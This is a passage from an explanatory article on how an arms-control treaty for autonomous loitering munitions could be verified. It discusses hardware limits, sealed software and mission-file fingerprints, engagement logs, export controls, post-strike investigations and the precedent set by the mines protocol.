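An arms control treaty can't simply require software that nobody can change. The American directive requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly, which is sensible because a munition that mistakes school buses for launchers needs correcting before more are fired. States would also refuse to let a rival read their recognition software, because it would reveal what the weapon fails to recognise.

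Inspectors could more easily check rules about hardware. They can see whether a munition has a radio that receives orders, as the team that examined the Molniya wreckage in Ukraine did. Battery or fuel capacity roughly limits how long it can stay in the air, and therefore how far it can search. A treaty could require a data link on every munition built to loiter, and cap the flight time of munitions without one. These rules would be crude, because a radio doesn't prove that an operator will use it, and a flight-time cap could restrict weapons that only fly to fixed coordinates.

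| Possible rule | What outsiders could check | When |
|---|---|---|
| A data link on every loitering munition | The radio | Before use |
| A maximum time in the air | Battery or fuel, roughly | Before use |
| A maximum search area | The mission file, if the state kept it | After use |
| A person approves each attack | The operator's records, if the state shares them | After use |
| No attacks on people | Little in advance; the pattern of strikes | After use |

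### Records that a state can't quietly rewrite

A sealed record would help check compliance with rules that depend on software. A state could compute a digital fingerprint of each software version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and deposit that code with a neutral body. The code would not reveal the file's contents. If somebody later alleged a forbidden attack, the state could produce the file, and the neutral body could confirm that nobody had edited it since the deposit.

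Sealing the mission file would be more useful than sealing the software. The recognition program may run to gigabytes that even its makers don't fully understand. The mission file is short enough for a person to read, and it records what a treaty would limit: the types of target, the area, the time and the fallback. Planners could seal it with a timestamp a minute before launch.

The weak point is that a state could seal only the files for its lawful missions. To detect this, inspectors would need to compare the number of sealed files with the number of munitions fired, which armies treat as secret in wartime. A fingerprint also can't prove that the archived file was the one on the weapon, and the weapon usually can't be checked because it has exploded.

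Armies already keep some of these records for themselves. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September requires software teams to record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Senate bill would go further by requiring records of target selection. Neither measure would let another state see the records, but both suggest that record-keeping isn't too burdensome for an army that is trying to move fast.

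Recorded engagement data (what the seeker detected, what the software proposed and what the operator did) would be the best evidence of human control, but also the hardest to obtain. Releasing the data would expose the seeker's weaknesses, and a state is most likely to do so when the data show it did nothing wrong. Even selective release would be useful. If Libyan forces had kept trustworthy logs of their Kargu-2 flights, they could have quickly settled an argument that has run since 2021.

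### Exports and investigations

Export controls apply to sellers, not users, but they can slow the spread of the more capable weapons. They work best for long-range cruise missiles, which few countries can build. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier states, is strictest about missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Loitering munitions are harder to control. A Lancet weighs only 12 kilograms, so it falls far below that threshold, and the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a small commercial computer of a kind that has many civilian uses. A seller can leave a search function out of the export version or make human approval compulsory, though a buyer with good programmers may be able to add the function later.

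Investigations after an attack have produced more public evidence than any of these methods. Investigators can usually find out what a weapon hit and often identify the weapon, as they did in Minab. It is much harder to establish how the weapon came to attack that object, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 showed. A ban on certain ways of choosing targets depends on establishing this.

Treaty drafters might do better to base some rules on outcomes. "No autonomous attacks outside a declared zone" is easier to check from craters and wreckage than "no attacks without adequate human judgement". A state at war would hesitate to tell the enemy where its munitions are searching for targets, but it could record the zone's boundaries in a sealed document before launch and open it years later.

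### Would an unverifiable treaty be worth having?

A sceptical government can argue that such a treaty would constrain only honest signatories. Its own munitions would return whenever they lost their communications link, while a rival could sign the same treaty and let its munitions keep searching for targets. This objection is serious if autonomous search gives a large advantage when communications are jammed.

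But states have accepted weapon rules without inspectors before, including in the CCW. Its amended mines protocol of 1996 requires that at least 90% of mines scattered from aircraft or artillery destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that disables any that remain, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. No international body tests the mines. Governments agreed partly because they didn't want their own troops walking into old minefields. Armies have a similar interest in munitions that stop searching before friendly forces arrive.

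The ease of changing software also weakens the sceptic's case a little. If a state had been free to develop and test its own search software in peacetime, it could load that software within days of discovering that another state had cheated, so the cheat's head start would be short. A treaty that allowed such development and testing would be easier for the United States to accept, but it would also be the kind most likely to collapse in the first week of a major war, when both sides would have the software ready and a strong reason to use it.
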